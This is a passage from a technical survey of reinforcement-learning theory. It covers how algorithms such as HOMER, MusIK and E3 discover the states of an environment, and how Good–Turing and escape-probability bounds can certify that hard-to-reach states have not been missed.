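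The witness distance is infinite for some pairs of states if the environment is periodic, so that the agent can return to a state only after multiples of some number of steps greater than one. AC-State may then merge states, however long its look-ahead. Levine and colleagues therefore add a second training objective, predicting the next latent state from the current one and the action, and call the combined method ACDF. They tested both methods on mazes with image observations, counting a run as a success if the learned decoder was good enough for planning. Both methods succeeded in all 20 training runs in an ordinary maze, but in a periodic one AC-State succeeded in 1 run out of 20 and ACDF in 19.

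The ring of six states is itself periodic, and neither method separates opposite states in it. Every action moves the agent by one place, so the number of places it has moved is even exactly when the number of steps is even. The model is given the number of steps, and the merged entries show the agent's movement up to multiples of three places. Together these determine its movement around the ring, so the model loses nothing by merging, however large k is. The next entry can also be predicted perfectly, because a move forward always leads from one merged entry to the next.

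The merged decoder is correct by Levine and colleagues' definition, because the ring is equivalent to three states that the agent controls and a clock that alternates between two values whatever the agent does. However, if s₁ is safe and s₄ is not, a safety check also needs the clock's value. A layered list avoids this merger if every episode starts in the same place, because s₁ and s₄ then never occur at the same step. But the list requires a separate set of states for every step.

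The corrected guarantee assumes unlimited data, deterministic control and a known bound on the diameter, which again excludes a robot that can break permanently. Levine and colleagues point out that the failures of AC-State are edge cases, and that looking D steps ahead should be enough if at least one state can lead directly to itself. Many robots can stay where they are, but a vehicle that must keep moving may not have such a state.

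Levine and colleagues' assumption about the data is the most restrictive condition for a certificate of completeness. They assume that whenever an action in one observation can lead to another observation within the relevant number of steps, the data include that combination with some fixed positive probability, so the agent must already visit every reachable state. ACDF can then stop the decoder from merging many of the states in the data, but it cannot find a state that is missing from them.

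Many current world models do not meet even the other conditions. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains its encoder with a one-step inverse model in environments with continuous states and actions. Transitions may be random, and the number of distinct codes has no limit. The paper reviews the theory of multi-step models but explicitly makes no claim that any of that theory's guarantees carry over.

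## Guarantees that give up on hard-to-reach states

PCID and HOMER provably reach every latent state, but only if the user knows a lower bound on η_min. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* calls this a strong assumption "that cannot be guaranteed or verified". Later algorithms instead let the user choose a threshold ε, and their guarantee does not cover states with η(s) below ε.

A bound on η_min is a claim about the environment and can be false, whereas a threshold sets which states the guarantee covers. For the arm, using 0.001 as the bound makes HOMER's guarantee fail for all 22 states, while using it as the threshold lets the guarantee hold for every state except R.

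### Significant states

Jin and colleagues developed this idea for states that the agent observes directly. They call a state s significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least equal to a chosen threshold, written ε here. Their example has a start state and four others. One of the four is unreachable, and another can be reached by only one action, which succeeds once in a million tries. At a threshold of 1 in 100,000, both states are insignificant, so the guarantee treats them the same way.

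The user supplies the names of all possible states, and the algorithm works through them.

1. For each state s and step h, it sets a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. The best policy for this reward is a homing policy.
2. It runs an existing learning algorithm, EULER, on this reward for N₀ episodes and keeps every policy that EULER tried. It changes each of them to take a random action in s at step h.
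3. It pools the policies for all states and steps, then runs N more episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the pool.
4. Once someone supplies a real reward, it estimates the transition probabilities from these N episodes by counting and computes a policy in the estimated model.

From here on, S is the number of states rather than the set. If N₀ is at least of order S²AH⁴/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, then with high probability the sampling in step 3 tries every action in every significant state at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could (Theorem 3.3).

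The proof also shows that EULER's policies reach a significant state, on average, at least half as often as the best policy does. Over N₀ episodes, they should therefore reach it at least N₀ε/2 times. For an environment as large as the arm's, that is on the order of 100,000 visits. If a named state never appears, it is almost certainly insignificant. A user who can name every conceivable state in advance therefore gets claim (b), discovery above a threshold.

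### Why the omission costs little reward

Suppose that rewards are never negative and that an episode's total reward is at most 1. Let Z be the set of omitted states, each with η(z) < ε. Let V(π) be the average total reward of policy π, and let G(π) be the same average when every episode that enters Z counts as zero. Then

G(π) ≤ V(π) ≤ G(π) + P_π(enter Z),

and P_π(enter Z) is at most the sum of η(z) over Z, which is at most S·ε.

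A planner that knows the dynamics of the other states can compute G without any information about Z. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest G, and π* the policy that is truly best. Then

V(π̂) ≥ G(π̂) ≥ G(π*) ≥ V(π*) − S·ε.

The planner therefore loses at most S·ε on any such reward. With 22 states and ε = 0.01, the loss could be 0.22, more than a fifth of the maximum. To keep it below 0.01, the user must lower ε to about 0.00045, and even that threshold omits R. The argument relies on both limits on the reward, and harms may not satisfy either.

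Jin and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so the total can reach H, and they count a state separately at each step. The same sum then gives SH·ε·H. If the user accepts a loss of Δ, a threshold of Δ/(2SH²) limits the omitted states' share of it to Δ/2. The arm has at most three states per layer and ten steps, so the threshold is Δ/600. This is about 0.00017 for an accepted loss of 0.1 out of 10, where R is negligible, and about 0.00008 for a loss of 0.05, where R becomes significant.

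### What the episodes pay for

Leaving out constants and logarithms, Jin and colleagues need

H⁵S²A/Δ² + S⁴AH⁷/Δ

episodes (Theorem 3.1). The second term pays for finding the policies. It grows only as 1/Δ because EULER's error for a state shrinks with η(s): its main part is about √(SAH·η(s)/N₀). To bring this below η(s)/2, N₀ has to grow as 1/η(s). An algorithm with an error of 1/√N₀ for every state would need 1/η(s)².

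The first term comes from estimating transition probabilities. In *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026) sketch a simple calculation that suggests rare states should make this term even larger. In their setting, many agents explore copies of one environment in parallel. The learner sends S/Δ³ agents towards each state–action pair. If at least 1/Δ² of them arrive, there are enough samples to estimate what happens next. If fewer arrive, the probability of reaching the pair is below about Δ/S, and the learner can ignore it. This method needs on the order of 1/Δ³ agents.

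But the learner can tolerate larger errors in rare states. If a policy reaches a state with probability q, then n episodes give about nq visits and an estimation error of about 1/√(nq). The error matters only in the fraction q of episodes that visit the state, so its effect is

q/√(nq) = √(q/n) ≤ 1/√n.

Rare states therefore need no more episodes than common ones, and 1/Δ² is enough. Barnea and colleagues turn this observation into an algorithm that works in H rounds, one for each step. They also prove that with only ρ < H rounds, the number of agents must be at least of order A^(H/ρ)/ρ. In an environment with the arm's four actions and ten steps, a single round would take about a million agents, which is also the number of episodes blind search needs to find L.

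Jin and colleagues' lower bound also comes from easy-to-reach states. In their construction, the agent can choose to go to any of n states, and each action there leads to each of 2n final states with almost equal probability. Someone could later put any reward on the final states, so the learner has to know all these probabilities accurately. This takes at least on the order of S²AH²/Δ² episodes.

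That bound holds even if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* lets them vary from step to step and proves a lower bound of order S²AH³/Δ². An algorithm that Ménard and colleagues published in 2021 already achieves this rate, so the rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors when states are directly observed.

The 2026 paper also replaces the separate EULER runs with a single run on a changing reward. Its bound is H³S²A/Δ² + H⁴S²A/Δ. With 20 states, four actions, ten steps and Δ = 0.1, the number of episodes needed to find the policies falls from 64 trillion to 160 million, before constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues' second term is "lower-order" only when Δ is very small. In this example it is the 64 trillion, while their first term is 16 billion.

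### MusIK: a threshold for rich observations

When observations are images, the agent cannot set a reward for reaching a state it does not yet recognize. Mhammedi and colleagues solve this in MusIK by training the agent to predict its own random choices.

To build policies for layer h, MusIK works backwards from layer h − 1. At each earlier layer t, it already has S continuations, which are partial policies for the steps between t + 1 and h. In a training episode, the agent reaches layer t with a policy from that layer's cover, takes a random action a, and follows a random continuation j. MusIK then trains a model to predict the pair (a, j) from the images at layers t and h. Since every pair is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

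P(a, j | s, s′) = P(s′ | s, a, j) / Σ over a′, j′ of P(s′ | s, a′, j′),

where s and s′ are the latent states at the two layers. The pair with the highest predicted probability is therefore the best way to get from s to s′. If two choices lead to s′ with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, the correct predictions are 0.75 and 0.25. Probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002 give the same predictions, but only a thousandth as many episodes then reach s′ and provide data about it.

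The main guarantee, Theorem 3.2, is as follows. Let ε and δ be between 0 and 1, and suppose that the class Φ of candidate decoders contains the true decoder. Let n be the number of episodes for each prediction model, and suppose that

n ≥ c·A²S¹⁰H²·(S³A·log n + log(|Φ|H²/δ)) / ε²

for a certain absolute constant c. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, MusIK returns a (1/4, ε)-cover of every layer. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of episodes is at most

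A²S¹⁰H⁴·(AS³ + log(|Φ|H²/δ)) / ε².

The guarantee does not depend on η_min. The user must still supply S or an upper bound on it, because MusIK trains S policies per layer. If the bound exceeds the true number of states, the extra labels stand for states that no policy reaches, and these fall below every threshold.

The class of decoders can be very large, because the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the class's size. A neural network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. But the class must contain the true decoder, and more data can't make up for its absence.

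For the arm, the bound is about 10²⁷ episodes at ε = 0.01, even without the term for the decoder class. Mhammedi and colleagues call the dependence on S, A and H loose and leave a better bound as an open question. The theorem proves that the minimum reachability assumption is unnecessary, but its bound is of little use for deciding how long to explore.

### How the proof imitates reachability

Simply exempting rare states breaks older proofs for layer-by-layer algorithms. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2023) explain in *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* that if the cover of one layer has an additive error of ε, the obvious argument shows only that the next cover has an error of at most Cε, for some constant C above 1. With C = 2, the bound grows from 0.0001 to about 0.1 after ten layers and exceeds 1 after 14, making the guarantee vacuous.

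Mhammedi and colleagues avoid this growth by comparing MusIK's policies with a restricted set of imaginary ones. They define an extended block MDP, which is the true environment plus a "terminal" action, available in every state, that sends the agent to an end state for the rest of the episode. MusIK never takes this action, which exists only in the proof.

Let ε′ = ε/(2S). The proof goes through the layers in order. For each state that no current policy reaches with probability at least ε′, it requires every policy to take the terminal action there. The policies that meet all these requirements are called truncated policies.

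- A truncated policy continues only through states that some truncated policy reaches with probability at least ε′ (Lemma 4.1). Within this set, the proof can reason as if η_min were ε′.
- For every state s, the best truncated policy reaches s with probability at least η(s) − Sε′ (Lemma 4.2). Stopping in one rare state loses at most ε′, and there are at most S such states.

In the simplified proof for directly observed states, MusIK has enough data to keep the error of each backward step below ε′/(2H), so the total error over at most H steps is no more than ε′/2. So if the best truncated policy reaches s with probability at least ε′, MusIK's policy reaches s at least half as often. The errors do not multiply from one layer to the next because the standard of comparison is the same in every layer.

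If η(s) ≥ ε, the best truncated policy reaches s with probability at least η(s) − ε/2, which is at least η(s)/2. MusIK's policy reaches s at least half as often as the best truncated policy, so with probability at least η(s)/4, which gives the 1/4 in the theorem. In the arm example with ε = 0.01, ε′ is about 0.00023, so the truncated policies stop in R. Stopping there does not lower the probability of reaching L, and it lowers the probability of reaching any failed state by at most 0.0001.

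The same idea works in low-rank MDPs, which include block MDPs as a special case. The first version of VoX, Mhammedi and colleagues' algorithm for low-rank MDPs, still assumed minimum reachability. The current version drops this assumption, and its bound also grows as 1/ε².

### Truncating the environment instead

Golowich and colleagues truncate the environment rather than the policies, by redirecting every transition into a hard-to-reach state to an end state. They study MDPs whose transition probabilities are linear in a few unknown features from a long list of candidates. For the special case of block MDPs whose decoder is a shallow decision tree, they give a complete algorithm that uses a number of samples polynomial in the size of the tree and runs in slightly more than polynomial time.

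The algorithm uses its covers to optimize new policies, but the covers account only for states that remain in the truncated MDP. The best policy in the real environment may pass through states that the truncation removed. The resulting error can be as large as a multiple of the truncation threshold, but the proof works only if the error is smaller than the threshold.

Golowich and colleagues resolve this by running the whole algorithm repeatedly. They prove that if the optimization fails, some of the policies the algorithm already has must enter truncated states with non-negligible probability. The next round therefore collects more data with these policies, and the states they reach well no longer count as truncated. Each failed round yields new states, which can happen only a limited number of times, so at least one round must succeed.

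The algorithm does not determine which round that was. It returns the covers from all T rounds, so the user knows that the output contains a good cover but not which one it is. A learner that draws policies from the combined set may lose a factor of T in coverage. The user also does not receive a list of the states left out, because truncation in both this proof and MusIK's depends on the true reaching probabilities, which the learner never computes.

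Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, removed the reachability assumption from HOMER itself. Their generalized version returns an additive ε-cover, which guarantees nothing for states with η(s) below ε. The algorithm relies on a method for "two-context regression", in which the learner sees pairs of images labeled 0 or 1 and must predict the probability of a 1, which depends only on the two images' latent states. This task is closely related to HOMER's problem of telling real transitions from imposters.

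Under a mild condition on the class of decoders, Rohatgi and Foster prove that an efficient method for two-context regression is necessary and sufficient for efficient reward-free exploration. An agent that can return to any earlier observation, as in some simulators, needs only an easier version of the regression with single images. In either case, the predictor must be accurate but need not contain a decoder, so an agent can have a cover of every state above the threshold without a list of those states.

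### Six algorithms compared

Some algorithms avoid the reachability assumption by optimizing one given reward. BRIEE adds a bonus to the reward that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N counts visits to a decoded state and action. The bonus leads the agent to try unfamiliar pairs, unless they are so hard to reach that the bonus is not worth pursuing. Rep-UCB also uses bonuses, but the learner must model how each latent state generates its images, including irrelevant detail such as the picture on a background television. OLIVE considers all predictions of future reward that fit the data and acts on the most optimistic one. It has the best bound of the three, but it is computationally intractable even when the agent observes states directly.

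The table combines the comparisons in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* and in Mhammedi and colleagues' MusIK paper. It omits constants and most logarithms. F is the number of candidate decoders, F′ is the number of candidate models of the images, and Δ is the permitted loss on a given reward. MOFFLE, like HOMER, explores without a reward but needs a bound on η_min.

| Algorithm | Episodes | Guarantee for hard-to-reach states |
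|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | A²H³S³·log F / Δ² | None for individual states |
| Rep-UCB | A²H⁵S⁴·log(F·F′) / Δ² | None for individual states |
| BRIEE | A¹⁴H⁹S⁸·log F / Δ⁴ | None for individual states |
| HOMER | AHS⁶(S²A³ + log F) / min(Δ², η_min³) | Covers all states if the bound on η_min is correct, otherwise no guarantee |
| MOFFLE | A¹³H⁸S⁷·log F / min(Δ²η_min, η_min⁵) | Needs all states to be reachable, otherwise no guarantee |
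| MusIK | A²H⁴S¹⁰(AS³ + log F) / ε² | Covers states with η(s) ≥ ε, none below |

The first three rows are of little use for a certificate. Suppose the arm gets its reward for ending the episode in the failed state. Any wrong first action is then optimal, and an algorithm can return a perfect policy without ever seeing L.

The last row is also not quite comparable with the others, because it counts only the episodes for the cover. To lose at most Δ on a later reward, Mhammedi and colleagues set ε = Δ/(2SH²), which multiplies the bound by 4S²H⁴, or about 19 million with 22 states and ten steps. The planning phase then needs more episodes, and their number also grows as 1/Δ².

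### The price of a lower threshold

To include R, a MusIK user has to lower the threshold ε from, say, 0.01 to 0.0001. The bound grows as 1/ε², so it becomes 10,000 times larger. But by the rule of three, seeing a state of probability ε once takes about 3/ε episodes under the best policy, and that number becomes only 100 times larger.

A learner can see a state by luck in a single episode, but to choose between policies it has to compare how often each one reaches that state. Suppose one policy reaches a common state in 50% of episodes and another in 51%. After n episodes, the typical error in each measured frequency is 0.5/√n, so the learner needs about 2,500 episodes per policy to reduce the error to 0.01, the size of the difference. If the difference were 0.0001, it would need about 25 million episodes per policy. MusIK's proof applies the same error limit to all states, so the limit has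 to be small enough for the rarest state the guarantee covers.

It is less clear that discovery itself needs this much data. Mhammedi and colleagues describe 1/ε² as the optimal rate for covers as well as for near-optimal policies, but the lower bound they cite, from Jin and colleagues, concerns policies for a reward. Jin and colleagues' own Theorem 3.3 gives a (1/2, ε)-cover of directly observed states using an amount of data that grows only as 1/ε. The same may be possible with images, but none of the six algorithms in the table has been proved to achieve it.

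### From a cover to a certificate

With a known cover, the agent can find the states by running every policy many times. For MusIK's (1/4, ε)-cover,

(4/ε)·ln(S/δ)

episodes per policy are enough to visit every state with η(s) ≥ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 22 states and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,400 episodes per policy for ε = 0.01 and 243,000 for ε = 0.0001. Training may also fail with probability δ, so the agent visits every state above the threshold with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

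However, Theorem 3.2 does not guarantee that the decoder gives each visited state its own entry. Like HOMER's classifier, MusIK's models can merge R with the failed state that follows a wrong first action. At a threshold of 0.0001, the agent would therefore visit R but might record it as the failed state.

The user can certify threshold discovery, claim (b), at the chosen ε. This requires a class of decoders that contains the true one, a known upper bound on the number of states, and some way to tell the visited states apart. This certificate does not establish complete discovery, claim (a), because an environment with one more state just below the threshold satisfies the same guarantee.

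The bound on the number of states also gives a version of claim (c), since at most S states can be missing. With 22 states and ε = 0.0001, every policy enters an unlisted state in less than 0.22% of episodes. To lower this limit to 0.01%, the user must divide ε by 22, which multiplies a bound that scales as 1/ε² by 484.

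## Estimating from data how much remains unseen

MusIK's guarantee bounds how often an episode can reach a state outside the list only if the user supplies a cap on the number of states. Data can provide such a bound, claim (c), without a cap. If an agent repeats one policy and new states have become rare, the next episode probably won't contain one. Statistical methods can turn this observation into a bound for that policy, and a planning calculation can sometimes extend the bound to every policy.

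### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose someone draws n independent samples from a fixed distribution over an unknown, possibly infinite, set of states. The missing mass M is the total probability of the states that do not appear in the sample, which is also the probability that the next draw is new. The Good–Turing estimate of M is

G = (number of states that appear exactly once) / n.

McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (2000) that Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book, and Turing wanted to know how likely it was that they had used the current sequence before.

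The estimate works because each draw can be treated as a fresh draw made after the other n − 1. Its state is new exactly when that state appears once in the full sample, and G is the fraction of the n draws for which this is true. A state with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass and p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the expected value of G, so on average G overestimates the missing mass by at most 1/n.

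An estimator that is correct on average can still be wrong in most individual runs. Suppose the arm's agent starts 10,000 episodes with a wrong action and records only the next state. There is a 37% chance that R never appears, which makes the estimate 0 when the missing mass is 0.0001, and a 37% chance that R appears once, which makes the estimate 0.0001 when nothing is missing. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can estimate the missing mass with small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample.

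### Why the confidence term dominates

A certificate needs an upper bound. McAllester and Schapire prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

M ≤ G + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/n).

Peper and colleagues apply this to a simulated vehicle. They divide its possible positions and headings into 1,000 equal cells, draw 10,000 random starting points, and record which cell the vehicle occupies one step later. In their example, 12 transitions between cells appear exactly once, so G = 0.0012. With δ = 0.05, the second term is

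4.56 · √(4.09/10,000) ≈ 0.0923.

The bound is therefore 0.0935, so with 95% confidence the unseen transitions have a total probability below 0.1. Almost 99% of this bound comes from the confidence term, so the bound would still be 0.092 if no transition had appeared exactly once.

Peper and colleagues also conclude that the model contains every transition with a probability of at least 10%. This would be true of any model, because a random starting point falls in any given cell with probability 0.1%, so no transition can be more likely than that. The limit on the total probability of missing transitions is still informative, because it means the model includes the right transition for at least 90% of starting points.

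Better constants lower the bound in the example to about 4.8%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses a later result on how far the missing mass can deviate from its average, and the 4.8% comes from combining that with McAllester and Schapire's corresponding result for G. But *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that any estimator has a worst-case squared error of at least about 0.25/n. With 10,000 samples, that means a typical error of about 0.5 percentage points in the worst case, several times the estimate.

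The bound also assumes that n is fixed in advance. Peper and colleagues' algorithm recalculates the bound after every sample and stops as soon as it falls below the target, so the algorithm has many chances to stop too early. To keep the stated confidence, a learner could check the bound only at a few planned sample sizes and divide δ among them.

### Testing a finished list

A learner can get a much tighter bound by separating discovery from testing. It first completes its list, then draws n fresh samples. Because the list is fixed, each sample is an independent trial with the same unknown probability M of revealing something not on the list. If none does, the rule of three bounds M. The table compares the two methods at 95% confidence, assuming the most favourable data for each.

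| Limit on the missing mass | Good–Turing bound, no singletons | Fresh samples, no discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,515 samples | 29 samples |
| 1% | about 850,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 85 million | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 8.5 billion | about 30,000 |

The test still works if it finds a few new transitions. Suppose the vehicle's first 5,000 samples determine the list of transitions, and 12 of the other 5,000 show transitions not on it. The upper limit on the missing mass is then about 0.4%, compared with 9.35% from the same total number of samples. Adding the new transitions to the list can only reduce the missing mass.

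### Probability is not a number of states

A limit on the missing mass does not limit how many states are missing. A mass of 0.001 could belong to one state or to a million states that each have a probability of one in a billion. Adding another million states with a combined probability of one in a trillion would leave almost every realistic data set unchanged.

Ecologists estimate how many species they have not seen, and software testers have borrowed their formulas. A fuzzer finds bugs in a program by automatically generating inputs and running the program on them. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treated the parts of the tested program as species and each run as a sample. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that such formulas tend to underestimate how much of a program is reachable.

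They designed an experiment to test a proposed remedy: wait until the number of parts seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The hypothesis is that, from then on, the number of parts seen once is an upper limit on the number still unseen. Its proponents proved this for the case where all parts are equally likely. It fails for the arm because, if every state except R has appeared at least three times, both counts are zero and the rule implies that no state is missing, even though R is unseen.

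### Samples that depend on each other

Good–Turing needs independent samples, but the states within one episode depend on each other. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) addresses this problem in fuzzing, where one run covers many parts of a program. In its example, four parts have appeared exactly once after 99 runs, so the Good–Turing estimate G is 0.04. The next run enters a branch with about 1,000 new parts, and G jumps to 10.21, which cannot be a probability.

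The formula actually estimates the average number of new parts per run. Lee and Böhme instead estimate the probability that a run discovers anything new, by counting the runs that contain at least one part seen in no other run. Here that is 3 of 100 runs, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their estimate was a fifth of Good–Turing's. The same count works for episodes, because an episode that enters a new branch may pass through several new states. The estimate does not come with a confidence bound.

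An agent that never resets has only one long sequence of dependent states. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) consider a process that usually stays where it is and occasionally jumps to a random state. With a million equally likely states and a 0.01 probability of jumping at each step, the process visits about 100 states in 10,000 steps, so the unseen states hold 99.99% of the probability. But each visit lasts about 100 steps, so hardly any state appears exactly once, and Good–Turing estimates the unseen probability at about 0.01%.

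Pananjady and colleagues' estimator, WingIt, changes the leave-one-out check. For each observation, it ignores everything within a window of τ steps and looks for the same state in the rest of the sequence. With a window of 1,000 steps, almost every visit in the example counts as new, and the estimate is close to 100%. They prove that the squared error is at most of order τ/n if τ exceeds the mixing time by a logarithmic factor. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps after which the starting state has little effect on the current state.

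The user has to know the mixing time, which can depend on undiscovered states. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 1 in a million chance of entering a separate region, and the same chance of leaving once it is there. In the long run, it spends half its time in that region. After 10,000 steps, however, there is a 99% chance that it has never been there, and a window of 1,000 steps shows no sign of the region. The mixing time is hundreds of thousands of steps, but the user could not learn this from the data.

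### When the explorer learns as it goes

Most modern fuzzers are "greybox", meaning they observe which parts of the program each input reaches and build new inputs from the promising ones. The probability of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the search. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that this makes estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the remaining risk, an error they call adaptive bias. An engineer who relies on these estimators might stop the search orders of magnitude too early.

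An exploring agent has the same problem. Suppose the arm's agent runs 100,000 random episodes and then learns to reach the ninth prefix state by searching layer by layer. If it tries a random action there, its next episode finds L with probability 1/4. A Good–Turing estimate from the whole record would be far below 1%, because nearly all the episodes come from a policy that almost never reached that state.

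A fresh test avoids adaptive bias if the agent chooses a policy after exploration and does not change it during the test, but the result applies only to that policy.

### Why the bound does not transfer to other policies

A list that lacks only L would pass a fresh test of 10,000 random episodes 99% of the time. The resulting upper limit on the chance that a random episode leaves the list would be 0.03%, although a policy that plays the right sequence always reaches L. In general, another policy can enter an unlisted state of the arm up to 1,048,576 times as often as random play does. To guarantee a limit of 1% for every policy, the learner would need about 314 million random episodes without a discovery. In an environment with 20 steps, it would need about a million times as many. The learner could use L1-coverage as a smaller factor than 1,048,576 only if it knew the true value of L1-coverage.

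### The escape probability

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced a calculation that covers every policy at once. Its algorithm, E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), treats a state as known once the agent has tried each action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. It builds a model of the known states and redirects every transition out of them to a single absorbing state that represents all unknown states. The agent can then compute the policy most likely to reach the absorbing state.

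Kearns and Singh prove that either some policy that stays among the known states is within α of optimal, or some policy reaches the absorbing state with probability greater than α/G_max, where G_max is the highest possible return. R-max, an algorithm also from 2002, avoids an explicit choice between the two by optimistically giving every unknown state the maximum reward. Jin and colleagues analyse a version without an external reward, in which the agent seeks only unknown states, and call the probability of reaching an unknown state the escape probability.

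These algorithms use the calculation to decide where to explore, but it can also serve as a certificate. If the policy most likely to escape rarely does so, then every policy rarely escapes. The bound follows in five steps, assuming for now that the agent sees latent states directly.

1. Divide the listed state–action pairs into those that the agent has tried many times (well-sampled) and the rest (under-sampled).
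2. Say that an episode escapes when it first uses an under-sampled pair, or first moves from a well-sampled pair to a successor that the agent has never seen after that pair. An episode that enters an unlisted state must have escaped, because the transition into its first unlisted state came from one of these pairs. So P_π(enter U) ≤ P_π(escape) for every policy π.
3. Let u be an upper limit on the total probability of unseen successors for any well-sampled pair. An episode has at most H transitions, so it escapes to an unseen successor with probability at most H·u.
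4. In the estimated model of the well-sampled pairs, work backwards from the last step to find q̂, the highest probability with which any policy reaches an under-sampled pair.
5. The estimates may be slightly wrong. Let e be the most by which the true probabilities of a pair's known successors can exceed the estimates in total. Each step then adds at most e, so the true maximum is at most q̂ + H·e.

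Together, these give

P_π(enter U) ≤ q̂ + H·(e + u) for every policy π.

The learner can obtain u with the fresh-sample test, in which it lists the successors it has seen for each pair and then tries the pair m more times. If none of these tries shows a new successor for any of the k pairs, the limit u = ln(k/δ)/m holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Adaptive exploration does not bias this test, because the next state has the same distribution each time the learner tries a given pair, whichever policy brought it there.

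For the arm, take k = 80 pairs, ten steps and δ = 0.05. With m = 7,378, u is 0.001. Suppose R has not appeared and every listed pair is well-sampled. Then q̂ is zero, and e does not matter because no known transition leads to an under-sampled pair. Every policy therefore enters an unlisted state with probability at most 1%, so every state with η(s) above 1% is on the list.

A physical arm could collect these samples in about 236,000 episodes, while the closure test needed about 6.6 billion. The escape certificate is weaker because it allows a residual of 1%, but it does not require bounds on η_min, transition probabilities or the number of states.

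R will probably appear during this many trials. The learner then lists it and repeats the test for the action that led there, with a smaller share of δ. The actions available in R remain under-sampled, but instead of visiting R thousands of times to try them, the learner can add the probability of reaching R to the bound. If R appears once in 7,378 further tries, the total stays below 1.2%, even with a generous allowance for the error in that frequency.

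Exploration towards under-sampled pairs must eventually succeed if the number of states is finite. Each episode with an escape probability above ε has at least an ε chance of reaching an unknown state, and each visit to one brings some pair closer to being well-sampled. Jin and colleagues conclude that at most about mSA/ε episodes can have an escape probability above ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where m is the number of samples that makes a pair known. Their full procedure picks an episode at random and uses its model without checking that its escape probability was low. The number of episodes it needs therefore grows as 1/δ, rather than as log(1/δ) as in most methods.

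*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) includes an empirical check. The agent plans a policy to reach under-sampled states, runs it n times, and marks it as stable only if no run reaches such a state. This check can expose a bad model, but passing it directly bounds the escape probability of that policy only. Bounding it for other policies still requires the calculation in the model.

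### Stopping when no policy is uncertain

Later algorithms calculate uncertainty directly instead of dividing pairs into two groups. RF-UCRL (Kaufmann et al., 2020) gives every pair an error allowance that shrinks as its sample count grows. The algorithm works backwards through the estimated model to find the policy with the largest accumulated error, which the agent follows next. It stops when this error is at most Δ/2.

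At that point, the algorithm certifies that planning in the estimated model loses at most Δ for any later reward. The model may overestimate the chosen policy's value by the largest error and underestimate the best policy's value by the same amount, so the loss is at most twice that error. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) uses the same argument for exploration under safety constraints.

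The certificate also bounds the probability of reaching a state the agent has never visited. If the reward is 1 in every such state, then every policy earns zero in an estimated model where untried actions lead nowhere new. Each policy's real value differs from this estimate by at most Δ/2, so no policy enters a never-visited state with probability greater than Δ/2. In 2021, Ménard and colleagues reduced the number of episodes needed by using an exploration bonus that shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

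However, the error allowance in RF-UCRL depends on the number of possible states, which the user has to supply. The stopping rule adapts to the difficulty of the environment, but the list of possible states must already exist.

Visit counts can also bound the reachability η(s) of an individual state s. *From Generative to Episodic* (Hopkins, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier result about a learning algorithm that runs with zero reward. After K episodes, the algorithm has sampled every state s at least K·η(s)²/(H²SA) times, so if a named state has no samples, its η(s) is below about H·√(SA/K). With 22 states, four actions and ten steps, showing that an unvisited state has η(s) below 1% would take about 88 million episodes, ignoring constant factors.

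### Finding everything within a step limit

If there are infinitely many states, an agent cannot sample them all, and a new one may always be within reach. In 2012, Lim and Auer proposed a goal called autonomous exploration that still has an end. The agent can return to the start whenever it likes, and it must find every state that it can reliably reach within a given number of steps on average. (The papers call this limit L; here it is k, since L is a state of the arm.)

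The average includes failed attempts and the resets between them. For the arm, L takes ten steps, while R takes about 20,000 because it requires roughly 10,000 attempts, each with one step for a wrong action and one for the reset. R is therefore out of scope when k = 100. This makes the role of k similar to that of 1/ε in a threshold guarantee.

Lim and Auer restrict the goal further, to states that the agent can reach within k steps by passing only through other states that already qualify. This excludes some states that are only a few steps away but would take too long to learn to reach. Suppose one action leads at random to any of a million rooms, and each room has a different correct action that leads to G. An agent that knew all the correct actions would reach G in two steps, but learning them would take millions of attempts. G does not qualify for small k, because the agent cannot reliably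 reach any particular room.

When the algorithm stops, it certifies with probability 1 − δ that its list contains every qualifying state, and it returns a policy for reaching each one in little more than k steps on average. The number of samples it needs depends on how many states lie within roughly k steps, even if infinitely many lie farther away. *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration* (2023) builds the list in layers. Once the agent has found one layer, with high probability it does not overestimate the distance to any missing state in the next, so it does not reject a state within the limit as too far away.

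### What decoding errors do to the counts

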